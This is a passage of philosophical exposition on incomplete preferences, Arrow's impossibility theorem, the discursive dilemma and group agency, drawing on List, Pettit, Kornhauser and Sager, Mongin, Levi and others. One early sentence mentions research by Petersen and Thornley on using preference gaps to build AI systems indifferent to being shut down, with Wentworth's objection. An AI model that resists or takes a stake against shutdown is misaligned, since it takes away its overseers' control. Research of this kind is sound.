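Petersen proves that an agent who follows his rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result also covers uncertain outcomes. If the probability of an event depends on what she plans to do after it, she has to reason backwards from her later choices.

Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent somehow picks a plan. From then on, she behaves as if she had complete preferences that fit that plan. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show it preferred the hay. Similarly, a woman who chooses the orchestra over A and A+ today might choose A+ if she faced the same choice again.

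Wentworth is right about any single plan. If she can toss coins to choose between plans, any plan that no other beats on all her standards maximises some weighted sum of them, for the same geometrical reason that an efficient bargain between Alice and Bob does. Someone watching her carry out the plan could describe her as maximising expected utility. But she did not have those weights before she chose, and she could equally well have followed another plan that fits different weights.

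How much this matters depends on why one cares about gaps. Petersen and Thornley hope to use gaps to design AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down. Wentworth replies that safety then depends on what a system does after it has picked a plan. The woman's plan determines which job she takes, but following it is not evidence that she has resolved her conflict.

### Foresight, memory and the available trades

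Planning protects an agent only from losses she can foresee. Suppose the woman keeps A because she doesn't know that B would have led to A+. She misses out on $1,000, but so would someone with complete preferences who slightly preferred A to B and was equally unaware. Petersen attributes such losses to ignorance rather than to gaps in preferences.

If she knows only that the better offer has an even chance of coming, then B is a gamble, and she may have no preference between B and A, in which case keeping A is not a mistake. But when similar trades come up repeatedly, as they do for John and David, an agent who always keeps what she has can expect to do worse by all her standards than one who settles on a policy in advance. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest for agents who face many such trades and consider each one separately.

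Unexpected offers can also narrow her later choices. Suppose she gives up A+ for the orchestra, expecting no further offers, and the law firm then offers her A. Thornley's policy requires her to refuse, although she has no preference between A and the orchestra. If she turns down a still better law job next year, she will have to refuse A+ as well. Each refusal raises the lowest law salary she can accept, so after enough of them she may behave much like someone who prefers music.

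Petersen proves that this process has limits. If new offers only rearrange options she already knew about, she remains as free to choose among the acceptable ones as before. If they bring new options, at least one option stays open in each group that she can compare with one another. For example, if she can rank the law jobs among themselves and the orchestra jobs among themselves, but can't compare any law job with any orchestra job, she can always choose between the best of each. His proofs for unforeseen options do not cover cases that also involve chance events.

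The policy also requires memory, which a group may lack. Suppose the hiring committee chooses the teacher over the researcher with the extra publication. The teacher withdraws a year later, and new members who have never seen the minutes appoint a researcher with a weaker record than the first. If the first researcher is no longer available, the new members have made no mistake. But suppose they could have offered the teacher better terms to stay, and let her go because they had no preference between her and the weaker researcher. Then the committee has ended up with someone worse than a candidate it could have had.

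## Whether conflicting rankings and judgments can be combined into one

The hiring committee might have avoided its loss by ranking all the candidates at the start and sticking to that ranking. Each member has their own ranking, so the committee needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several rankings or sets of judgments into one.

Majority voting is a good rule for choosing between two options. As List explains in *Social Choice Theory*, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. With three or more options, majority preferences can be circular, as they were for Condorcet's voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better.

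### Arrow's theorem

Arrow imposed five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in their now standard form.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
- The Pareto condition: if every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
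- Non-dictatorship: no member is such that the group shares all her preferences whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how its members rank A against B, and not on where they put C. (This condition is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries.)

He proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are at least three options.

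The clash is easiest to see in a group of two. Suppose that when Nora prefers A to B and Omar prefers B to A, the group prefers A to B. Now let Nora rank the options in the order A, B, C, and let Omar put B above both of the others. The group still prefers A to B, and it prefers B to C because both members do, so it must prefer A to C. We have not said how Omar ranks A against C, and by independence the group's preference between those two can depend only on how the members rank them. So the group prefers A to C whenever Nora does. Repeating this reasoning for other pairs shows that the group follows Nora's preference on every pair, which makes her a dictator. If the group had instead preferred B to A at the start, the same reasoning would make Omar the dictator.

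Calling A and B a tie doesn't help. If Omar ranks the options B, C, A, the group ties A with B and prefers B to C, so it must prefer A to C, siding with Nora against Omar. The rest follows as before.

By the Pareto condition, all the members of a larger group together always get their way. If we divide any set of members who always get their way in two, we can use Condorcet's three rankings to show that one of the two parts also always gets its way. Repeating this leaves a single person who always gets their way.

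### Giving up a condition

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others think that some of the theorem's conditions are too strong.

Arrow defended the demand for a ranking partly by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the order in which it considers its options. Charles Plott pointed out that this requires less than a full ranking, because the group's indifference need not be transitive as long as its preferences are. However, Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this allows give a veto to everyone in some set of members. The group prefers A to B when everyone in that set does, and never when anyone in it prefers B. If every member has a veto, the group is much like Wentworth's pizza committee, and a large group like this would hardly ever prefer one option to another.

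Relaxing the first condition is more promising, since members' preferences are often alike in some way. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears are deciding how hot to make a shared pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot first, then warm, then cold. Mama ranks cold first, then warm, then hot. Baby ranks warm first, then hot, then cold. If the options are lined up by temperature, each bear likes an option less the further it is from that bear's favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape along the same line, majority voting always produces a ranking. The top option is the middle voter's favourite, which here is Baby's warm porridge.

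The bears disagree about how hot porridge should be, but they all judge it by temperature, and that is enough for their rankings to be combined into one. David Miller suggested that discussion could bring people to this sort of agreement, and List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that it sometimes does. Discussion will not always work, because people may still care about several things at once. A hiring committee that cares about research, teaching and administrative skill may be unable to arrange its candidates along a single line.

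A group could also give up independence. In a Borda count with four candidates, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to their second, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of his list, B drops to 9 and A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The first voter could move B down dishonestly to make A win. Borda is said to have replied to complaints about such voting that his scheme was for honest people. The two selves in de Clippel and Eliaz's model also violate independence, because they too count places on a list.

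Independence and the restriction to rankings both exclude information about how strongly people feel. Arrow accepted this because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Voters could instead grade each option as, say, excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group could rank the options by their median grades. This rule meets all five conditions once we restate them for grades, but it requires voters to mean much the same by "good". Michael Morreau has shown that if their standards may differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's follows. Amartya Sen found, similarly, that the impossibility remains when we know how much utility each person gains only on her own scale, but disappears when we can compare one person's gain with another's.

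### Three judges and a contract

Groups also have to combine beliefs. Suppose three judges are hearing a claim for breach of contract. All three accept that the defendant is liable if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

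Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three judgments contradict the law that every judge accepts. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed such cases in 1986, and the problem became known as the doctrinal paradox. Pettit later argued that it can arise for any group that gives reasons for its decisions, and called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) compares two procedures that lead the court to opposite verdicts. In the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and the breach and then deduce the verdict, so they find the defendant liable. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on liability, so they find him not liable and give no collective reasons.

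The premise-based procedure gives the court a verdict it can explain, but it can override a unanimous group. List describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons. Suppose one of three legislators cares only about the habitat's beauty, another only about its rare species and the third only about tourism, and each thinks one good reason is enough to protect it. Each reason loses by two votes to one. If the legislature deduced its policy from these votes, it would leave the habitat unprotected even though every member wants to protect it.

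### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They imposed three conditions on rules for combining yes-or-no judgments on linked claims, such as two premises and their conjunction.

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of judgments, as long as each member's are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: it treats all members alike, so it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
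- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

No such rule always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under deduction, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

The contract case proves this for three judges. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the court's view of a claim depends only on how many judges accept it. If two are enough, the court accepts that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the court must still take a view on whether there was a contract, so it sides with the one judge who denies it. By systematicity, a lone judge must then prevail on the other two questions as well. The court therefore finds no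 contract and no breach but holds the defendant liable, which is also a contradiction.

To avoid contradicting itself, a court has to give up at least one of these conditions. It could suspend judgment on any claim that lacks strong support. Suppose a court of nine judges accepts a claim only if at least seven vote for it. A consistent judge accepts at most two of the three claims "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable", so the nine judges can cast at most 18 votes for them. Accepting all three would take at least 21 votes, so the court can never contradict itself in this way.

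The court may still fail to draw conclusions that follow from what it accepts. If seven judges accept that there was a contract and seven accept that it was breached, as few as five may accept both. That is too few for the court to accept that the defendant is liable, even though it accepts both premises. Its beliefs are like Lewis's about the street and the railway, except that the court can't correct them unless some judges change their votes.

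A court could instead give priority to some of its members. It might let its expert on contracts decide whether the contract was valid and its best judge of evidence decide whether the defendant broke it. Or it could give priority to some claims, as the premise-based procedure does. Whoever decides which claims count as premises then has some control over the verdict.

As with the bears, deliberation can help even if the judges still disagree on the answers. Suppose discussion convinces them that they differ only in how much proof they demand. The least demanding judge finds both a contract and a breach, the next finds only a contract, and the strictest finds neither. The majority's judgments then match those of the middle judge, which are consistent.

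### One person with several criteria

A single person may face similar problems, because she has many aims and they may conflict much as people do. Kavka (1991) makes this point in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, where he questions what he describes as a common view among philosophers and economists that individuals escape these problems. They often assume that a person's choices reveal her values accurately. But two of her aims may even leave her in an internal prisoner's dilemma, where she pursues each without regard to the other and serves both worse than she could have.

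Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause had already applied Arrow's theorem to a single person in a 1986 essay. Its title refers to Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. They suppose that a person ranks all her options from each of several points of view, and they ask how she could combine these rankings into one. If her method has to meet Arrow's conditions, one point of view must win every time. Economists who give each consumer a single utility function therefore assume that she has solved this problem, even though they think a society can't solve it.

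Experimental support for the idea goes back to Kenneth May, who followed his theorem about majority voting with an experiment on individuals. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that people who judge by many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
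|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

The students saw the candidates only two at a time, on separate occasions, and could not declare a tie. A is ahead of B in intelligence and wealth, B is ahead of C in intelligence and looks, and C is ahead of A in looks and wealth. Anyone who chooses the candidate with more advantages in each pair will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, forming a cycle like that of Condorcet's voters.

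According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), 17 of the students ranked the candidates in a circle. The other 45 did not, including 21 who ranked the candidates by intelligence.

Chance alone could explain the number of circles. Two of the eight ways to answer the three questions are circles, so if all 62 students had tossed coins, we would expect about 15 or 16 circles, close to the 17 observed. The direction of the circles is much better evidence. All 17 ran the way that counting advantages predicts. If these students had reached their circles by guessing, the chance of that would have been 1 in 131,072, so some students evidently did treat their criteria as voters.

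Most of May's participants did not choose in a circle, even though he had designed the candidates so that anyone who counted criteria would. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He (2021) had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for both short and long relationships, and found that their preferences were rarely circular. May's experiment shows that one person can combine her criteria by majority vote, but gives no reason to think she has to.

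Choosing whichever of two options is better on more criteria can lead a person in a circle, even when the criteria are equally important and the margin is large. With twelve options and twelve criteria, each option can beat the next on eleven criteria, and the last can beat the first on eleven. The method is still hard to resist when we know only how the options rank on each criterion. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give the example of two options compared on twelve equally important criteria, where one is better on eleven.

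### Whether a criterion can change its ranking

In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to a person weighing values. Voters could rank the same candidates in any order, so a voting rule must handle every possible set of ballots. But a criterion such as pay can rank three given jobs in only one way, because a different ranking would require different jobs. Hurley concluded that there is no reason to require a person's method to handle every possible set of rankings, and without that requirement Arrow's proof does not work.

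Some later theorems avoid this objection because they deal with only one set of rankings. They replace independence with a neutrality condition, under which the group must treat two pairs of options alike if its members divide over them in the same way. This would be absurd for a person weighing criteria such as pay and interest. Suppose law pays more than the orchestra but interests the woman less, and a bank pays more than a school but interests her less. Neutrality requires her to decide both cases the same way, even if law pays $50,000 more than the orchestra and the bank pays $50 more than the school. Hurley rejects these theorems as well.

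Her argument about the domain is less secure for a person who needs a method for future choices. The woman may have to compare jobs she has not yet heard of, and her criteria could rank the next three offers in any order, so her method must handle every combination of rankings. But it may still take account of how large the differences are, which Arrow's framework leaves out. It therefore matters whether she can compare the strength of her criteria.

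### Comparing strengths

Suppose a woman can express what she cares about in a job on one scale, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Job | Pay | Hours | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

If she compared the jobs in pairs by counting advantages, she would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But A is only slightly ahead of B on pay and interest and far behind on hours, so B is better overall. The totals give the order B, C, A, which isn't circular. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can make such trade-offs, and are more inclined to when they notice that their preferences are circular.

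The best reason to think a person is better placed than a group to combine conflicting rankings is that she has some access to how much each thing matters to her. She also doesn't have to rely on voters, who can misreport their preferences.

However, the lawyer-clarinettist can't fill in the table. She knows that a year of making music is worth more to her than a little money and less than a great deal, but she has no exact figure between those limits. Her difference from a group therefore lets her rank only some of the jobs.

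People can also sometimes compare one another's gains. If one friend mildly prefers the seafood restaurant and the other would be ill there, they can tell whose preference is stronger without a theory of utility. Levi was not convinced that societies should always avoid such comparisons.

How hard it is to combine rankings depends more on what the choosers know about how strongly each ranking favors one option over another than on how many choosers there are. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice who wants to buy a computer and knows only how several magazines rank the models. A majority of the magazines may rank the first model above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. The buyer is one person, but she faces a group's problem because she has only other people's rankings to go on. A panel of doctors choosing a treatment is in the opposite position, because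 it has many members but only one patient's interests to weigh.

### Combining beliefs as well as values

Comparing the strengths of people's preferences is not always enough to combine them when people also disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem, which makes a group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, assumed that the members all had the same credences. Philippe Mongin studied the case where their credences differ.

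Suppose two people can undertake a project in which they each lose 0.1 whatever the weather. If it rains, the first also gains 1 and the second loses a further 1. If it stays dry, the second gains 1 and the first loses 1. Each has a credence of 0.9 that the weather will favour them, so each expects a net gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 and wants to go ahead.

Now suppose that they form a group that averages their credences and adds up their utilities.

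| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member, by her own credences | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Second member, by his own credences | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Group, with credences of 0.5 and summed utilities | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The group rejects a project that both members want. Averaging their credences does not cause this, because the sum is −0.2 in either weather, whatever the group's credences are. If the group's credences stayed at 0.5, unequal weights would not make the project acceptable either, because it would be worth −0.1 to each member. The group can accept it only by favouring the same member in both its weights and its credences.

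A group whose credence lies between its members' credences will still fail to respect unanimity in some cases. Suppose the first member has a credence of 0.9 in rain, and a bet that affects only her pays her 1 if it rains and costs her 8 if it stays dry. She values the bet at 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the second member is indifferent. A group with a credence of 0.7 in rain would value the bet for her at 0.7 − 2.4 = −1.7. If the group gives her interests any weight, it will turn the bet down unless it adopts her credence. Similarly, bets that affect only the second member require the group to adopt that member's credence of 0.1. The group can't have both credences, so to respect unanimity in every case it must give one member's interests no weight.

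Mongin proved a general result of this kind in 1995. When members' credences and utilities both differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences must adopt one member's credences and utilities. His proof does not use Arrow's independence condition, and it already lets the group use information about the strength of members' preferences.

The weak point is the demand to respect unanimity. The two people agree about the project only because they disagree about the weather, and together they will lose 0.2 whatever the weather does. Mongin himself later called such agreement spurious. The three legislators also agreed for different reasons, but any of their reasons could be sound without making the others false. The two people's reasons can't both be sound, so a group that wants to act on a defensible view of the weather has grounds to override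 them. If they are only betting their own money, though, they may reply that they never asked for a common view.

A single person usually avoids Mongin's problem. The lawyer-clarinettist has the same beliefs about how likely the orchestra is to close whether she is considering her wish for security or her love of music. She would face the problem only if her beliefs changed with the value she was considering, as they might for someone whose mind is divided into compartments.

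### Levi's answer to Arrow

The proposals so far keep the requirement that the group have a single ranking and relax some other condition. Levi drops that requirement. He observes that Arrow's conditions rule out every way of resolving a conflict between citizens. Non-dictatorship stops the society from adopting one citizen's ranking, and the ban on comparing people's gains, together with the remaining conditions, stops it from adopting any other. "Arrow gets a contradiction by insisting that society resolve conflict anyhow," Levi writes. If a person can choose rationally while her values still rank her options differently, a society can too, and it doesn't need the single ranking that Arrow's conditions rule out.

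On this account, Condorcet's three voters face no paradox. All three options are admissible because each is ranked best by one voter, while a fourth option that every voter ranked below A would not be. The voters may choose among the three by lot or by voting in an agreed order, as long as they don't say that the winner was best for the group. Similarly, in the case of the project that depends on the weather, a group that regards both members' credences and both members' utilities as permissible may go ahead or refuse, because some combinations of credences and utilities favour the project and others don't.

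Levi concedes that Arrow's result remains troublesome. He accepts that a society may leave some conflicts unresolved, but objects to imposing conditions under which it could never resolve any. He would therefore relax those conditions in some cases, since a society may sometimes have good grounds for comparing its citizens' gains, or even for giving priority to the values of a few of them. When it has no such grounds, he thinks it should not adopt any ranking as the one to maximise.

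His answer removes the contradiction but gives little guidance on what to choose, because in a large society almost every option is somebody's favourite and therefore admissible. It can also rule out a compromise, as it did the phased withdrawal that George and Tony considered.

The answer works best for groups that have a default outcome. The court of nine can rule for the defendant because the claim against him failed to win seven votes, without finding either that the contract was invalid or that he kept it.

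## Which groups should aim at one consistent view

Some philosophers think a court or a legislature owes people more than a decision reached by default. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin holds that a political community should be as consistent and principled in its decisions as we would expect a responsible person to be, a virtue he calls integrity. His example of a law without integrity is a "checkerboard" law that bans racial segregation on buses but permits it in restaurants. Such a law might be a compromise between two camps of voters, but no principle supports both halves.

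Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One* (2004), question how far groups can meet this ideal. They distinguish consistency within one decision, which is about how the members' views on a single question fit together, from consistency over a series of decisions. Dworkin writes only about the second. His imaginary judge, Hercules, looks for the principle that best fits the results of his court's past rulings, whatever reasons the judges gave at the time. Hercules works alone, so he never has to decide what to do when his colleagues agree with him on one issue and outvote him on another.

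When a majority's reasons point one way and its conclusion the other, Philip Pettit thinks the group should follow its reasons. He argues that a group may impose a burden on its members only if it has committed itself to the claims that justify the burden and has given members a chance to contest those claims. Kornhauser and Sager reply that a group in this position can't be consistent about both reasons and conclusions. Comparing the group to a single person doesn't show which to sacrifice, because an ideally coherent person would never have to choose.

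### Tastes, facts and principles

Kornhauser and Sager start with three friends who are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant.

| Friend | Where is the food better? | What does she choose by? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia | Bistro | Food | Bistro |
| Lisa | Ribs | Food | Ribs |
| Jane | Ribs | Distance | Bistro, which is nearer |

The bistro wins by two votes to one. If the friends had first voted on what should matter, food would have won, and a second vote on which restaurant had the better food would have led them to eat ribs. Yet nobody would think the bistro was a mistake. Jane is entitled to prefer a short walk to a good meal, and Lisa has no reason to doubt her own taste when she learns that Patricia's is different. Majority voting treats the friends as equals and roughly maximises their satisfaction, which is reason enough for their choice. Kornhauser and Sager think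 legislatures often make decisions of this kind, such as which local projects to fund.

Judgments of fact are different because they can be wrong. Suppose three officials must decide whether to impose drastic cuts in car emissions. They agree that the cuts are justified if and only if present technology would lead to disastrous warming and no new technology will prevent it. Kornhauser and Sager argue that the best way to vote depends on how sure the officials are. The probabilities below illustrate this, assuming the two conditions are independent.

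| Official | Disaster with present technology | No rescue by new technology | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

For each condition, two of the three officials think it is probably met, so separate votes on the conditions would lead to the cuts. But all three think the cuts are probably unnecessary, so in this case they should vote directly on whether the cuts are needed.

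Now suppose that the first official gives both conditions a probability of 0.95, the second gives them 0.95 and 0.45, and the third gives them 0.45 and 0.95. The second and third officials still think the cuts are probably unnecessary, since each gives the combination about 0.43. But the first gives it 0.90, which raises the average to 0.59. Voting on the conditions now seems better, because it takes account of the first official's confidence. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz have shown formally that neither procedure is always better at finding the truth.

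Judgments of principle raise a further difficulty. Suppose a community split into three equal groups is considering whether to relax its abortion restrictions. The first group supports the restrictions because it believes abortion takes a person's life. The second opposes them because it believes they violate gender equality, and the third because it believes they violate personal autonomy. Two thirds want to relax the law, but only one third accepts each reason for doing so, so separate votes on the reasons would leave the law unchanged.

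Kornhauser and Sager reply that the opponents may be more certain that the restrictions are unjust than of any theory about why. People often begin with a firm judgment about a particular case and revise their principles to fit it. The shared judgment that the law is unjust may then be the community's real reason for changing it. A court can more easily tell reasons from conclusions, because legal doctrine lists the questions the court must answer. Even so, Kornhauser and Sager would let judges vote in each case on which procedure to use.

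They also argue that a group can't limit its concern for reasons to one decision at a time. For example, a town council might consider three proposals.

| Proposal | Is the town growing? | Is its reservoir large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a second reservoir | Yes | No |
| Only repair the old reservoir | No | No |
| Approve a large housing estate | Yes | Yes |

Each proposal makes sense if the council accepts the answers beside it. A council that passed all three would have a reason for each, but a resident who objected to the repairs could point out that the council had voted twice that the town was growing. The council can justify its decisions by its reasons only if those reasons are consistent across all its decisions. Kornhauser and Sager doubt that legislatures could do this, since they take up bills in a haphazard order and their membership changes.

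A legislature also acts for other people. Two thirds of the citizens might want a law for the same reason while their representatives want it for different ones. If the representatives voted reason by reason, they could defeat the law over a disagreement the citizens don't share.

### Groups that speak with one voice

In a 2005 reply, Christian List and Pettit argue that a group must be consistent whenever it presents itself as a single speaker whom others can hold to account. This may apply even to the friends choosing a restaurant. If the same diner always loses the vote, she may ask the others to justify their choices. They can explain any one evening by saying "Two of us preferred it," but that hardly answers a complaint about all of them. If they reply that they always pick the cheapest place, she can hold them to that the next time they pass over a cheaper one.

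In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit describes a political party with three members that decides its policies by majority vote. In March it promises not to raise taxes, in June it promises to spend more on defence, and in September it considers spending more on everything else.

| Member | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
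| B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each party member has a way to balance the budget, but the policies the majority supports can't be funded without borrowing. Voters would ridicule the party for this. An opinion poll might find the same three majorities among the public, but nobody would accuse the public of contradicting itself, because it never committed to acting on the results.

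Pettit thinks almost any group with a purpose is in the party's position. To pursue its purpose, it has to judge what to do, and these judgments build up into a record that will eventually bear on a new question. If the group ignores that record, its actions will work against one another, and neither members nor outsiders will be able to rely on what it says. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) similarly holds that a group agent needs a spokesperson or some other agreed voice through which it can make and honour commitments.

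This is a good argument for keeping a group's commitments consistent, but a weaker one for requiring its members to agree on their reasons. The party's voters can complain about its three promises without knowing why anyone voted for them. The opponents of the abortion law can agree that it should change while giving two justifications for changing it. A group needs shared reasons only when it owes someone an explanation, as a court does to the party that loses, or as Rovane's department did to the student who asked why she had to learn German. So List and Pettit's reply leaves much of Kornhauser and Sager's criticism unanswered.

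List and Pettit also describe a straw-vote procedure for keeping a group's commitments consistent. Members take a provisional vote on each new question and check the result against what the group has already decided. If the result fits, it becomes the group's view, and if not, the members look at all the conflicting judgments together and decide which to give up. In September, the party would notice that it couldn't pay for its plans and have to drop a spending increase or take back its promise on taxes.

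If the party followed the simpler rule of letting earlier decisions stand and deriving later ones from them, the order of the votes would determine its policy. If it had voted on both kinds of spending first, it would have committed itself to raising taxes, which two of its three members oppose. The straw-vote procedure gives members a chance to avoid this, but they must still give up at least one of the three policies, each of which a majority supports. If they always solved the problem by abandoning an old promise, nobody would take the party's promises seriously.

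### Acting against the group's own judgment

A group that reasons from its record can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts, like the legislature that would leave the habitat unprotected. In another of Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

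| Worker | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote on the three conditions and derive the decision from the results, the chair can announce that the group intends to give up the rise, although every worker is against it. Pettit concludes that the group has a mind of its own, in the sense that its judgments and intentions can differ from those of all its members. He adds that it is a mind of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", with no perceptions or feelings and opinions only about its own business.

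Such a group can also fail to do what it has decided. In *Akrasia, Collective and Individual* (2003), Pettit describes an agent as akratic when its own attitudes require it to do something and it doesn't do it, even though conditions are normal. If the workers all vote to keep the money when the time comes to buy the equipment, without having reconsidered any of the three conditions, the group is akratic by this definition. Pettit argues that looser collections of people can't be akratic. If the workers had never claimed to reason as a group, the second vote would have replaced the first.

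Pettit thinks this helps to explain akrasia in individuals. Following Korsgaard's reading of Plato, he describes it as a disorder in an agent's constitution, in which she fails to achieve the unity she claims when she speaks for herself. But a dieter who eats cake acts against his own judgment, and may feel torn as he does it, whereas the workers are each doing what they think best, and none of them holds the judgment they are ignoring. We can call this weakness of will only if we already accept that the judgment belongs to the group.

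Hernandez Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, applies the idea to governments that have the means to act on climate change but repeatedly fail to. In a 2019 survey, most Americans said their country was doing too little. Hernandez Flowerman argues that a government can be weak-willed because it has procedures for reaching decisions and keeps its identity when its members change. The public as a whole can't be, on this view, because it has no such procedures.

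### Whether a group could rely on its reasons

If Kolodny is right that people who respond fully to their reasons will be coherent without trying, the same might be true of groups. Lara Buchak and Pettit argue against this in *Reasons and Rationality: The Case of Group Agents* (2015). A group learns about the world through its members, so Buchak and Pettit treat the members' support for a claim as the group's evidence for it. In the contract case, a court that followed each majority would be responding to its reasons, but it would still contradict itself. Buchak and Pettit conclude that groups need requirements of coherence in addition to reasons, and this casts doubt on Kolodny's view of individuals too.

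In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden answers that a majority's opinion is not the group's evidence, because evidence has to be true and majorities can be wrong. The three claims that won majorities can't all be true, so the court's evidence can't include all of them, and any two of them would rule out the third.

Buchak and Pettit could reply that the votes themselves are facts. Two judges accepted that there was a contract, which is some evidence that there was one. Hedden's view can accommodate this, because a court that treats votes as evidence has to consider them all together. It would see that the majorities can't all be right and would have to work out which was most likely to be wrong. The court contradicts itself only if it responds to each vote as though it didn't know about the others.

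Hedden leaves open what a group's evidence is, and the answer can make a large difference. Suppose someone draws an object at random from an urn with equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. One member of a group learns only that the object is black, and the other learns only that it is a cube. Each should have a credence of 1/2 that it is a black cube.

| What counts as the group's evidence | What the group knows | Credence in a black cube |
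|---|---|---|
| Whatever at least one member knows | It is black and it is a cube | 1 |
| Only what every member knows | It is black or it is a cube | 1/3 |

Under both accounts, the group should not adopt the credence its members share. Hedden accepts this because people can have the same credence for different reasons. He is most sympathetic to another account, on which a group's evidence depends partly on how the group is organised. For example, if two departments hold all the relevant files between them but never send each other anything, it is doubtful that the company has the evidence in both sets of files.

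A group that bases its credences on its evidence also avoids a problem with averaging. Suppose one investor has a credence of 0.25 that a rival will close, and 0.05 that the rival will close and the company's sales will rise. Another investor's credences are 0.75 and 0.6, respectively. If the rival closes and each investor updates before they average, their credences in rising sales are 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, which average to 0.5. If they average first and then update, they get 0.325/0.5 = 0.65. Averaging first gives more weight to the investor who expected the closing. Hedden thinks the group should believe what its total evidence supports, so the question of which step comes first doesn't arise.

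Hedden's argument, like Kolodny's, works only if each body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to each claim, which many philosophers deny. Hedden also concedes that his approach is less plausible for preferences, where even Kolodny rejects that assumption. A hiring committee could have circular preferences among three candidates without going against its reasons, just as the lawyer-clarinettist could among three jobs. Hedden also describes what a group ought to believe but leaves the group to find a voting procedure that produces those beliefs.

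### Members who vote strategically

List and Pettit's argument that some groups have minds of their own assumes that members say what they think. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that members care what their group decides and will often vote to get the result they want. In the company, worker A believes the danger is serious but doesn't want to give up the pay rise. If A votes that the danger is not serious, that condition fails by two votes to one, and the workers keep the rise. B or C could get the same result by changing one vote. The company's official view may then be that there is no serious danger, even though two of its three workers believe there is.

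Moen concludes that we can explain the group's view only by looking at what its members want, and that we should stop treating such groups as agents. Known results about voting also imply that no procedure can guarantee that members vote honestly. List and Pettit have suggested ways to make members prefer to do so, but Moen doesn't expect them to work in practice.

The objection weakens the idea of a separate group mind more than it weakens the demand for consistency. After A's false vote, the company's record is consistent, and a worker who later gets a shock can hold the company to its claim that the danger was slight. But the false vote makes the record a less reliable guide to the truth. Voting on reasons is therefore riskier when members have a large stake in the outcome, as the workers do, than when they mainly want to get the reasons right. Judges may have less at stake, but a judge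 who badly wants a particular verdict has the same incentive to vote falsely as A.

### Intentions without a full set of beliefs

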